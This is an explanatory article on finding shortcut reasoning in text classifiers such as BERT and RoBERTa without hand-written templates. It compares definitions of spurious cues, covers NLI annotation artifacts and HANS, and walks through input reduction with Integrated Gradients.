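# Finding shortcut reasoning in language models and measuring how much it matters, without hand-written templates

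## What shortcut reasoning is and why templates miss some of it

In shortcut reasoning, a language model relies on a cue that gives right answers on data like its training data but wrong answers on data from elsewhere. *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning* (Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model trained on film reviews to tell positive opinions from negative ones. If many positive reviews in the training data mention Spielberg, the model may learn to label any sentence containing "Spielberg" as positive. This rule works fairly well on other film reviews but fails on news articles, where the name can appear in good news or bad.

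In many tests for shortcuts, a researcher guesses at a cue and writes sentences to check for it. These sentences follow a template, a fixed form that is either a frame with slots to fill or a list of words. A template can confirm the guess or count against it, but it will not reveal a cue that nobody suspected. Haraguchi and colleagues instead start from the model's predictions, extract the words those predictions depend on, and score what they find on unfamiliar data.

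### Two tasks

The models are text classifiers, programs that assign a piece of text one label from a fixed set. In sentiment analysis, the text might be a product review or a tweet, and the labels are usually positive, negative and neutral.

In natural language inference (NLI), a classifier takes one sentence, the premise, as true and decides what that implies about a second sentence, the hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis is definitely true, neutral if it might be true, and contradiction if it is definitely false. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reprints an example from the instructions for one large dataset. The premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", and contradicts "The pets are sitting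 on a couch".

That dataset is SNLI, which has about 570,000 pairs. Paid crowd workers were given a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. MNLI, a successor with about 393,000 training pairs, used the same procedure with premises from fiction, letters, telephone speech and other genres. In both datasets, the hypotheses therefore came from people working quickly through a repetitive job.

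Most of the classifiers in this research are versions of BERT or its relative RoBERTa, which learn in two stages. In pretraining, software replaces some of the words in a large body of text with a placeholder called the mask token, and the model learns to predict the missing words. BERT was pretrained on about 16 gigabytes of text and RoBERTa on about 160. In fine-tuning, the model trains further on labelled examples of a single task, such as the MNLI pairs. The mask token remains available after fine-tuning, so an analyst can use it to replace a word in an input and see whether the model's label changes.

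### Test scores and the definition of a shortcut

Developers normally split a dataset at random into training and test sets. The test set is then IID (independent and identically distributed) data, meaning that it comes from the same distribution as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data belongs to the same task but comes from a different distribution. For example, Haraguchi and colleagues take a sentiment model trained on tweets and test it on Amazon reviews.

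Three measures come up repeatedly: accuracy, precision and F1. Accuracy is the share of all test items that the model labels correctly. Precision is calculated for one label at a time. For the label "negative", it is the share of items marked negative that really are negative. Recall is the share of truly negative items that the model marked negative. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) using the formula 2PR/(P + R). If 40 out of 100 reviews are negative, and a model marks 50 as negative, 30 of them correctly, its precision is 60%, its recall is 75% and its F1 is about 67%. When there are several labels, evaluators usually average their F1 scores.

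A high score on IID data is not enough to tell which rule a model has learned. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a toy network that learns to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore solve the task by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. All three rules also work on an IID test, where the positions follow the same pattern. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, the network did no better than random guessing, so it had learned to go by position.

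Geirhos and colleagues use cases like this to classify decision rules by the data they work on. Only some possible rules fit the training data, and fewer also work on a test set from the same distribution (IID). Among those, the intended solution also works on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, while shortcuts fail there. Haraguchi and colleagues therefore define a shortcut as a rule that performs well on IID data and badly on OOD data. This definition spares them from asking people to judge every cue, although rival definitions do rely on such judgements.

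The definition relies on the ideas of an intended rule and OOD text, both of which are less clearly defined than they seem. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder". Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023) point out in *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization* that the field has no formal definition of OOD text, so almost any sample can qualify once a model has failed on it. The stars and moons example avoids this problem because the experimenters changed only one thing. Tweets and Amazon reviews differ in length, subject, vocabulary and much else, so a drop in the score between them does not by itself indicate a shortcut.

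### A correlation in the data and its use by a model

A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and a label that holds in a dataset but not for the task in general. It is a property of the data, and a given model may or may not use it. The early history of the subject shows how easily people confuse the presence of a correlation in the data with a model's use of it.

In 2018 two groups trained classifiers on only the hypotheses of NLI datasets. The label describes the relation between a premise and a hypothesis, so a classifier that sees only the hypothesis should not do well. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) reached 69% accuracy on SNLI in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, where always choosing the most common label gives 34%. Their classifier beat that baseline on six of the ten datasets they tried. To find out why, they computed how often the hypotheses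 containing each word had each label. In SNLI, "Nobody" appeared in 52 hypotheses, all of them contradictions, and 88% of the 108 hypotheses with "sleeping" were also contradictions. Most SNLI captions describe an activity, so writing that the person is sleeping is an easy way to contradict them.

Gururangan and colleagues classified 67% of SNLI and about 54% of MNLI correctly from the hypotheses alone, using a classifier that treats text as a bag of words and word pairs. They also found that negation words ("nobody", "no", "never", "nothing") were strong signs of contradiction. Length was informative too. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens (words or pieces of words), while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer, perhaps because workers wrote them by deleting words from the premise. Even the most informative words were fairly rare, so Gururangan and colleagues concluded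 that the workers had used many different strategies. For the same reason, a hand-written list of cues is likely to be incomplete.

These findings concern the data, not the models trained on it. To test how the cues affect models that read both sentences, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into Easy ones, which their premise-blind classifier had got right, and Hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on the Easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the Hard part. They took the gap as evidence that such models rely heavily on the cues. The gap does suggest some reliance, but 72.7% is far above what a model using only the blind classifier's cues would score. Such a model would get almost every Hard item wrong, because these are the items on which those cues mislead.

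Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this more directly. They took SNLI items that simple models could solve from surface cues and rewrote only the premise, so that the correct label changed but the hypothesis and its cues did not. A RoBERTa model that reads both sentences then gave the new correct label in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six possible label changes, and in 42% for the change from neutral to entailment. These figures are rough, with 50 items for each change, and come from a single model. Still, they show that a model trained on a dataset full of cues can often override those cues but sometimes fails to.

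In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) found, across ten datasets and four tasks, that models' reliance on part of the input depended mainly on the data. They automated a similar test by replacing the premise with one chosen at random from another item. Two unrelated sentences should nearly always be labelled neutral, so a model that keeps its earlier answer of entailment or contradiction has probably ignored the premise. They stress that a classifier trained only on hypotheses is a different model from the one being tested, so it cannot show what the tested model does.

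### What a template test is

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, started from the guess that models that read both sentences might predict entailment whenever the hypothesis is built from the premise's words. This rule gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". In MNLI's training set, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that support this lexical overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise, which a model could treat as a special case.

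Their test set, HANS, consists of sentence pairs generated from templates. One item has the premise "The doctors visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctors". Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, but the correct label is non-entailment. A program fills each template with different nouns and verbs to make 1,000 pairs, so thirty templates give 30,000 items. The suspected rules give the right answer on half of these. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI. All four did almost perfectly on items where overlap gives the right answer, but mostly scored below 10% on the others, where guessing would score 50%. BERT scored about 84% on MNLI's own test data but 0% on items that swap subject and object, like the one above.

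These figures depend on the model and how it was trained. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, raised BERT's overall accuracy on HANS from 54% to 62.5% by fine-tuning it for longer, and a large RoBERTa model reached 77%. The improvement depended on the few MNLI examples that break the overlap rule. When Tu and colleagues removed the non-entailment examples with the most overlap from the training data, most of the pretrained models fell back to near-random accuracy on HANS. The severity of a shortcut therefore has to be measured for each model, because training on the same dataset can leave one model much more reliant on the shortcut than another.

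*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a tool that uses templates to test models on sentiment analysis and other tasks. One template is "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." The user lists options for each slot ("didn't" or "can't say I"; "love" or "like"; "food", "flight" or "service"), and the software generates every combination, such as "I didn't love the food". All the resulting sentences are negative. Google's commercial sentiment service failed on 76.4% of them when Ribeiro and colleagues tested it. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

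### What templates cannot find

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that templates depend on the user's creativity in filling the slots. CheckList therefore uses a masked language model to suggest words. For "I really {mask} the flight", the suggestions include "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". This widens a test's vocabulary, but a person still has to think of the template and the kind of failure to look for.

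Templates can miss shortcuts that nobody suspects. Haraguchi and colleagues applied a method that doesn't use templates to a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI, and it found the expected link between negation and contradiction. It also linked the label neutral to "soon" in the hypothesis and to the pair "is" and "always". The researchers had not seen either link reported before. A tester could have written a template for "soon", but had no particular reason to. Testing every possibility is impractical, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens yields about 450 million pairs alone.

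A failed template test can also be hard to interpret. If a model calls "I didn't love the food" positive, it may be responding to "love" alone, or to "food", or it may never have learned how negation works. McCoy and colleagues say only that their results are consistent with the suspected rules. The failure rate on generated sentences doesn't show how often the problem will arise in practice, which depends on how often real text contains the cue and how often the cue misleads the model there.

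Templates can test for abstract cues, which the method of Haraguchi and colleagues does not cover. These cues, such as word overlap between two sentences or the length of a hypothesis, do not depend on particular words. Haraguchi and colleagues look only for token-level cues, which are specific words or combinations of words, such as "Spielberg", or "not" together with "bad". They leave abstract cues to future work, so their method would not have discovered the reliance on overlap that HANS was built to test.

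Relying on abstract cues can seriously harm a model's performance. Elangovan and colleagues examined a BERT-type model trained to find statements in biomedical abstracts that one protein phosphorylates another (attaches a phosphate group to it). They fitted a small decision tree to surface features, including the length of the shortest stretch of text containing both proteins and a typical verb. On the test set, the tree agreed more with the model's predictions than with the correct labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 against 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement). This suggests, but does not prove, that the model relied on how close together these words were. Experts checked 30 of the model's confident predictions on new abstracts and found 6 correct, a precision of 20%, compared with 62.5% on the test set. To find the cue, Elangovan and colleagues had to read through the model's predictions and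 devise the features themselves, so their method still depended on guesswork, though it was better informed.

### The order of work

Researchers who want to find shortcuts without guessing at them, and to know which ones matter, first need to define a shortcut, because comparing performance on two kinds of data will not always pick out the same words as human judgement. They then need to search for candidates. Each candidate has a trigger, which is the token or set of tokens that leads the model to a label. The trigger and label together form an inference pattern, such as "never" → contradiction.

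A search may return hundreds of patterns, most of them harmless, so each needs a score for its influence on the model's behaviour. Haraguchi and colleagues combine three measures to produce this score. Two of them depend on the OOD data, and a poor choice of data can make a harmless word look harmful or hide a harmful one. An analyst must then verify that the model responds to the word itself, because a word can accompany a label, or even the model's errors, without affecting its predictions. After that, the analyst can reasonably change the training data, retrain the model, or decide not to trust it on certain kinds of text.

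## Decide what will count as a shortcut

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, discuss a model that learned to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. It had picked up on a small metal token that technicians place on the patient, in the corner of the image. Each hospital puts the token in a slightly different position, so the model could use it to predict how common the disease was there. Critics could object to this cue because it has nothing to do with the lungs, because it would fail at a fourth hospital, because no doctor would diagnose that way, or because wrong diagnoses harm patients. Bell and Wang found all four kinds of objection in the machine learning literature. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, but very few of the 65 papers in their first sample relied on a formal causal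 definition.

These objections all lead to the same conclusion about the metal token, but they often lead to different conclusions about words. Research on text classifiers uses four main definitions of a shortcut or spurious cue, and a word such as "good" meets some of them but not others.

### Failure on unfamiliar data

Haraguchi and colleagues define shortcut reasoning by its behaviour, as reasoning that succeeds on IID data and fails on OOD data. They prefer this definition to human judgement because people can misjudge which reasoning is rational and checking patterns by hand is slow. To apply it, an analyst needs a trained model and two labelled datasets for the same task, and has to choose cut-offs for "success" and "failure".

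The drawback is that many words that most people would call good evidence also meet the definition. In Haraguchi and colleagues' sentiment experiment, almost all the qualifying triggers were words like "worst" and "Excellent". They noticed that the neutral Amazon reviews often mix praise and complaint, as in "I hate the wrapping, but it works pretty well", and they suggest that the model relies on one opinion and ignores the other. That is plausible, but mixed reviews might also be hard for a model that considers both opinions. A word could meet the definition in either case, because the definition depends only on the scores.

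Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, point out that defining spurious cues by their failure to generalise still requires a subjective choice about how large an effect matters. They also give a reason to keep some cues that fail in new contexts. Writers leave most of the context unstated, so readers need default assumptions, which will sometimes be wrong. For example, when they wrote, the best answer to "who is the president of the U.S.?" was Joe Biden, although that answer is wrong if the question is about 2019 or the television series *The West Wing*.

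A defender of the behavioural definition can accept this, because the definition is meant to find where a model will go wrong, and anyone who plans to use the model on new text needs to know that whether or not the cue was reasonable. A more serious problem is that the definition misses any objectionable cue that works equally well on both datasets.

### Human judgement

*Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) notes that classifiers that detect toxic comments may associate the names of ethnic groups with toxicity, because those groups are often harassed. If the same groups are harassed in the OOD data, the association will hold there too, and comparing scores may not reveal it. But the names themselves are not toxic, and a classifier that relies on them will treat harmless comments about these groups unfairly.

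Wang and Culotta call a correlation between a word and a label genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be "a determining factor" in choosing the label, and spurious otherwise. They rely on human annotators to decide which is which. Two people judged each word and agreed on 96% of them, with most disagreements coming from slang and abbreviations. A model's own weights are a poor substitute for these judgements. In a simple classifier trained on film reviews, "seagal", the name of a martial-arts actor, had a larger weight than "failure".

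The annotators did not have to judge every word. Wang and Culotta used 200 to 300 labelled words to train a second classifier that sorts the rest. For each sentence containing a word, their program looks for a sentence without it that has a very similar context, and compares the labels. It matched the positive "it's refreshing to see a movie that" with the negative "it's rare to see a movie that", which suggests that "refreshing" affects the label. It matched "under the direction of spielberg" with "under the direction of kevin", and both sentences were positive. The word classifier reached an AUC of 0.66 to 0.82. (AUC is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen spurious word above a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5.)

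The usual objection is that such judgements are subjective. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021), which had crowd workers check its results, concedes this and adds that the answer can depend on the context. The 96% agreement comes from sentiment and toxicity, where a single word often carries much of the label. In NLI the label describes a relation between two sentences, so it is harder to say whether "not" determines it. Schwartz and Stanovsky use this example, noting that some researchers list "not" as an artifact of NLI datasets, though it could equally be a genuine sign of contradiction.

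However, any definition seems to need a judgement about the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from TU Darmstadt, illustrates this with photographs of land birds and water birds, in which the water birds usually have water behind them. The background is a spurious cue if the task is to classify birds by their own features, but if the task is to classify them by habitat, the background is the relevant feature and the bird's appearance is spurious. The photographs and labels could be identical for both tasks. The survey therefore defines a spurious correlation as any correlation, however strong, between the label and a feature that is irrelevant to the intended way of solving the task.

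*UNMASK* (2026) uses a large language model to make the first judgement about what counts as a shortcut. The model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that recur but are "not logically necessary for the classification task". For each pattern, it also writes a short justification and code that checks whether a text contains it, so every text gets the same check. A later stage uses counterfactual edits, which are minimal changes to a text that add or remove a cue. The initial list still depends on an opinion about what the task requires, though the opinion comes from a language model instead of an annotator.

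### Any correlation with a single word

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) avoids judging words one at a time. It argues that in language understanding, every correlation between a single feature and a label is spurious. "Amazing" is more common in positive film reviews than in negative ones, but the paper treats this as a fact about how people write reviews. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can also appear in negated or sarcastic sentences, and so doesn't choose a label from that word alone.

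Gardner and colleagues call a task a competency problem if no single feature gives any information about the label. With two labels, each label then has probability 0.5 among the examples containing any given word. With three labels, the probability is 1/3. They use a simple model of biased sampling to show how real datasets depart from this.

Suppose that someone is collecting reviews from a perfectly balanced source. Whenever a review contains "amazing" and is negative, the collector rejects it with probability r and draws another. The collector keeps everything else. Of the reviews drawn that contain "amazing", half are positive, and all of these stay. The other half are negative, and a share of 1 − r of them stay. The probability p that a review with "amazing" in the finished dataset is positive is therefore

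p = (1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − r)/2) = 1/(2 − r).

The replacement draws follow the same procedure, so they don't change this ratio, and neither does the frequency of the word. With no bias (r = 0), p is 0.5. If the collector rejects half of the negative reviews with "amazing", p rises to about 0.67, and if all of them, to 1. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the result resembles the effect of many human biases, not that people build datasets this way. Collecting more data in the same way leaves p unchanged but reduces the random variation around it, so a large dataset will show statistically significant correlations even when the bias is slight.

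To detect these correlations, they use a z-test. Let n be the number of times a word appears, p̂ the share of those appearances that have a particular label, and p₀ the share expected without bias. Then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

The z-statistic measures how many standard errors the observed share is from the expected share. Gardner and colleagues applied it to SNLI, with p₀ = 1/3 and a significance level of 0.01. They tested about 28,000 words, so they divided that level by 28,000 (a Bonferroni correction) to limit false positives. With this correction, a word needs a z of roughly 5 to count as an artifact.

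The test accounts for both the strength of a correlation and the amount of evidence for it. In a dataset with three equally common labels, a word that appears 16 times, always with the label contradiction, has a z of (1 − 1/3)/√((2/9)/16), or about 5.66. A word that appears 1,600 times, 40% of them with contradiction, has a z of (0.4 − 1/3)/√((2/9)/1,600), which is also about 5.66. Earlier researchers had often ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of p̂ divided by the overall share of the label. With natural logarithms, the rare word has a PMI of 1.10 and the common one only 0.18, so PMI would rank the rare word far higher.

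The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is poor for a word seen only 16 times. The exact probability that all 16 occurrences have a given label by chance is (1/3)¹⁶, or about 2.3 in 100 million, roughly three times the normal estimate for this z. The word would still pass the corrected threshold here, but an exact binomial test is safer for rare words.

In SNLI, the z-test flagged many words with only modest PMI. "For" and "to" had the highest z for neutral, and "there" had the highest for entailment. Gardner and colleagues then tested whether such words affect trained models by giving the models single words as input. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. An ALBERT model (a compact relative of BERT) fine-tuned on SNLI gave the label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-z words. For a RoBERTa model trained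 on RTE, an NLI dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI, the difference was only 2 points. These results show that a model leans towards a label when it is given the word alone, but as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, it may treat the word differently in a full sentence.

Schwartz and Stanovsky object that the argument extends beyond single words, because context can also reverse the meaning of a pair. In their example, a training set of four phrases labels "very good" and "not bad" positive, and "very bad" and "not good" negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the set is balanced. A model that memorised the pairs would still call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs would mean giving each one both labels equally often, which would leave nothing in this dataset to learn. In general, if the longest text has n words, balancing every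 combination of up to n words removes all the information about the labels.

Gardner and colleagues admit that their choice of what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary. They also agree that the correlation between "amazing" and positive reviews is useful to anyone who only wants an accurate review classifier. But their definition is meant for testing whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment. A cue that lets the machine ignore the rest of the sentence undermines that test, even if the cue is usually right.

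### Informative words and words that should not matter

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, questions whether all these correlations should be treated the same way. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" might correlate with positive reviews, but reviewers who dislike pizza are much easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" also leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

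Eisenstein distinguishes two properties that the statistical definition conflates. A feature is uninformative if knowing only that feature does not change the probabilities of the labels, which is the condition Gardner and colleagues impose. A label is counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing only that feature never changes the label. Eisenstein uses a toy grammar to show that neither property implies the other.

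Each sentence in the grammar names a food, then has a phrase such as "is" or "isn't", and ends with an adjective. Suppose 40% of the reviews praise pizza, 40% criticise sushi, 10% criticise pizza and 10% praise sushi. Reviews containing the word "pizza" are then positive 80% of the time, so the word is informative about the label. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes a sentence's sentiment, so the label is invariant to which word is used. Eisenstein regards such correlations as the ones worth removing.

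Now suppose that both foods receive equal praise and criticism. Half of the positive reviews use "is delicious" and half use "isn't disappointing", while half of the negative reviews use "is disappointing" and half use "isn't delicious". Every word now appears equally often with both labels, so the z-test detects nothing. Yet changing "isn't" to "is", or "delicious" to "disappointing", always reverses the label, so a model has to use both words to get the answer right.

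This perfect balance is fragile. If positive reviewers use negation slightly more or less often than negative reviewers, at least one of the two words becomes informative, even though nothing is biased in the ordinary sense. Richer grammars need even more such coincidences to keep words uninformative, so nearly every word in real text will be somewhat informative. Eisenstein concludes that a word must correlate with the label to be a spurious cue in the causal sense, but that correlation alone is not enough. Efforts to clean data should concentrate on words that correlate with the label even though the label should be invariant to them. Identifying those words takes knowledge of the task, which Eisenstein argues any meaningful definition of spuriousness requires.

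### Necessary and sufficient words

Invariance works well for "pizza", but many of the best-known shortcuts involve words that do affect the label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) describes these words using two probabilities from the theory of causation.

The probability of necessity (PN) applies to examples that contain the word and have the label. It is the probability that the label would change if a different word that fits the context took its place. The probability of sufficiency (PS) applies to examples that have neither the word nor the label, and it is the probability that putting the word in would produce the label. For a feature X with the value x, a label y and a given context, Joshi and colleagues write

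PN = p(Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, Y = y, context)

PS = p(Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, Y ≠ y, context).

Here Y(X = x) is the correct label the example would have if X were set to x. Averaging over contexts gives one PN and one PS for each word-label pair. Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS.

The word "Spielberg" has a low probability of necessity (PN) and a low probability of sufficiency (PS) for positive sentiment. "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" stays positive if you replace his name with another director's, and adding his name to a bad review doesn't make it positive. Joshi and colleagues call such features irrelevant.

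The word "not" has a high probability of necessity (PN) for contradiction but a low probability of sufficiency (PS). In their example, the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time", and removing "not" removes the contradiction. But "not" isn't sufficient, because plenty of hypotheses contain it without contradicting their premises. It isn't always necessary either. "The woman angrily remarked 'This will not work!'" contradicts "The woman was happy" with or without the "not".

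Haraguchi and colleagues put "good" in the same category as "not". Replacing "good" with "bad" or "long" in "The film is good" removes the positive label, so "good" is often necessary. Its PS for positive sentiment is probably higher than that of "not" for contradiction, because many sentences contain nothing that would reverse the meaning of "good". The PS is still below 1, because putting "good" into "The film is not ..." doesn't make the sentence positive.

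To estimate PN, Joshi and colleagues had a RoBERTa model replace the feature, then labelled the altered examples themselves. The estimates were 0.8 for negation words, 0.7 for word overlap between premise and hypothesis, and 0 for punctuation. They are rough, since they come from a set of only 20 examples, and they also depend on the replacements. If the model keeps replacing "good" with "great" or "excellent", the measured PN of "good" will be low, even though the sentence needs some word of that kind.

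The main objection is that, read strictly, the definition is almost as broad as Gardner and colleagues'. A feature has zero spuriousness only if it produces the label in every context, and Joshi and colleagues accept that perhaps no feature of natural language does. They suggest treating a feature as non-spurious when its PS is high, which again requires a cut-off. Measurement also takes a lot of work, because no dataset records what the labels would have been after a change, so people have to read the altered texts. Joshi and colleagues reply that knowledge of the task is often enough to tell a high value from a low one. The distinction also implies that a good model's predictions should stay the same when an irrelevant word changes, but should respond to a necessary word in combination with the rest of the sentence.

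### How "good" can be a shortcut

PN and PS describe the task, not any particular model. A necessary word becomes part of a shortcut when a model treats it as sufficient. In "This movie is not good", the word "good" is necessary for finding the label, because changing it to "bad" would turn the sentence into mild praise. But a model that labels every sentence containing "good" as positive and every sentence containing "bad" as negative will get both versions wrong.

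Joshi and colleagues describe two ways in which a model can rely too much on a necessary word. The training data may link the word to one label more closely than the language does, as when crowd workers write contradictions by adding "not". Or the model may have failed to learn how the word combines with others, for example in a double negation. Balancing how often the word appears with each label corrects the imbalance in the data but doesn't guarantee that the model will learn the combinations.

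"Spielberg" and "good" need different tests. An analyst can test for a shortcut based on "Spielberg" by replacing the name and checking whether the prediction stays the same. Replacing "good" is uninformative, because a sound model's prediction should often change as well. The analyst has to keep "good" in place, alter its context so that the correct label changes, and check whether the prediction changes too. The new context can also cause errors, so a wrong prediction doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut.

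### Matching the definition to the purpose

The table applies the four definitions to three inference patterns.

| Definition | What to measure | "Spielberg" → positive | "not" → contradiction | "good" → positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | A model's scores on IID and OOD data | A shortcut if it works on film reviews and fails on, say, news | A shortcut in the MNLI model that Haraguchi and colleagues tested | A shortcut if the model fails on OOD text with negation or mixed opinions |
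| Human judgement | Annotators' answers about the word | Spurious | Open to dispute | Genuine |
| Statistical | Counts of words and labels | Spurious if the two correlate | Spurious if the two correlate | Spurious if the two correlate |
| Causal | Correct labels after changes to the text | Irrelevant | Necessary but not sufficient | Often necessary but not sufficient |

The behavioural definition suits someone who already has a model and wants to use it on a new kind of text, such as a company moving a sentiment classifier from tweets to product reviews. It measures failure on the new text. The z-test is more practical for a team that is still building a dataset, since it needs only counts and the team can repeat it as the data comes in. It will flag many words in a large dataset, so its output is best used as a list of words to inspect.

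Human judgement is hard to replace when a cue would be unacceptable even if it were reliable. For example, if a toxicity classifier reacts to the name of an ethnic group, good scores on every available dataset don't make that fair.

Necessity and sufficiency matter most when someone has to decide what to do about a shortcut they have found. Hiding "Spielberg" from a sentiment model does almost no harm, whereas hiding "worst" removes information the model needs. The behavioural definition doesn't separate these cases, so anyone who uses it has to sort the results before changing the model. Some will be hard to classify, such as the link between "soon" and neutral in the MNLI model. A hypothesis that something will happen soon often adds a detail that the premise leaves open, and in those sentences "soon" is part of the reason neutral is correct, even though the link looks arbitrary at first.

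## Find candidate triggers without templates

Haraguchi and colleagues found the link between "soon" and neutral by masking the words of an input, least important first, until the model changed its prediction. The words still visible just before the change become a candidate trigger. This technique, called input reduction, doesn't require a list of suspected cues, but its results depend heavily on how you measure each word's importance to the prediction.

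### Integrated Gradients

An attribution method scores how much each part of an input contributes to the model's output. Haraguchi and colleagues use Integrated Gradients, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017).

A simpler score is the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when one number in the input changes slightly. The gradient can mislead when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a score of zero, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. The same can happen with a classifier that is already almost certain of its answer.

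Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by starting from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, and adding up the gradients on the way to the real input. Language models represent each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and for text the usual baseline is an embedding of zeros. Let x be the input, x′ the baseline, and F the probability that the model gives to its predicted label. The score for the i-th number in the input is

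IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real text, so the integral is the average gradient along that line. In the example with x = 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole change in the output. To score a token, analysts usually add up the scores of all the numbers in its embedding.

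The scores for an input always sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points. They found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, although a translation system needed up to 1,000. If the total isn't roughly correct, the program should use more points.

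### Masking until the label changes

Haraguchi and colleagues apply input reduction to one input at a time. In plain pseudocode, the procedure is:

```
for each input x in a sample of IID data:
    label  = the model's prediction for x
    scores = the Integrated Gradients score of each token, for that label
    order  = the tokens, from lowest score to highest
    current = x
    for each token in order:
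        previous = current
        current  = current with this token masked
        if no unmasked tokens remain:
            leave the inner loop
        if the model's prediction for current is not label:
            leave the inner loop
    record: unmasked tokens in previous → label
```

Input reduction does not use the correct label, so it looks for what a prediction depends on whether or not the prediction is right.

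Haraguchi and colleagues illustrate the method with a sentence that reduces to the pattern "don't", "like" → negative. With invented numbers, a model might give the label negative a probability of 0.93 for the sentence "I don't like this new phone" and 0.20 for the baseline. The scores are 0.01 for "this", 0.02 for "I", 0.03 for "phone", 0.04 for "new", 0.28 for "don't" and 0.35 for "like". They add up to 0.73, the difference between the two probabilities, as completeness requires. The program masks "this", "I", "phone" and "new" in turn, and the prediction stays negative. When it also masks "don't", leaving only "like", the prediction changes to positive. The program then goes back one step and records "don't" and "like" as the trigger for negative.

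The result depends on "like" getting a high score for the label negative. The word suggests a positive opinion when it appears alone, so its score could easily have been below zero. The program would then have masked it first and might have ended with "don't" as the only trigger. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between features. Input reduction can find combinations of words, but only when every word in the combination happens to score near the top.

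Haraguchi and colleagues state that the procedure produces concise triggers without redundant words. This will often be true, but the recorded trigger is not always the smallest set of words that keeps the label, because the program tries only one order of masking and stops at the first change of label. If masking "don't" changes the label, the program never checks whether "don't" would have been enough without "like".

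The procedure is also slow. With 50 points on the line, scoring one input takes 50 gradient calculations, and each masking step then needs another prediction. Haraguchi and colleagues therefore sampled 1,000 random inputs from each split they examined, which is about 0.25% of the pairs in MNLI's training set. A sample of that size has a 37% chance of missing a cue that occurs in one input in a thousand. The patterns they extracted from training and test data differed but were of similar kinds, namely negations in NLI and opinion words in sentiment analysis. A larger sample would probably add more patterns of the same kinds, and perhaps some rare ones of other kinds.

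In the NLI experiment, most of the triggers that qualified as shortcuts came from the hypothesis, and only a few came from the premise. This fits the earlier finding that the hypothesis alone is enough to predict many of the labels.

### Where input reduction goes wrong

Sometimes masking never changes the label. A classifier has to choose a label even when every token is masked, and if it labels such an input neutral, many neutral predictions may stay neutral throughout the masking. The program then records the last remaining token, which is the one with the highest score. Haraguchi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee such a pattern is genuine. An analyst can check which label the model gives to a fully masked input and flag every pattern that came from an input whose label never changed.

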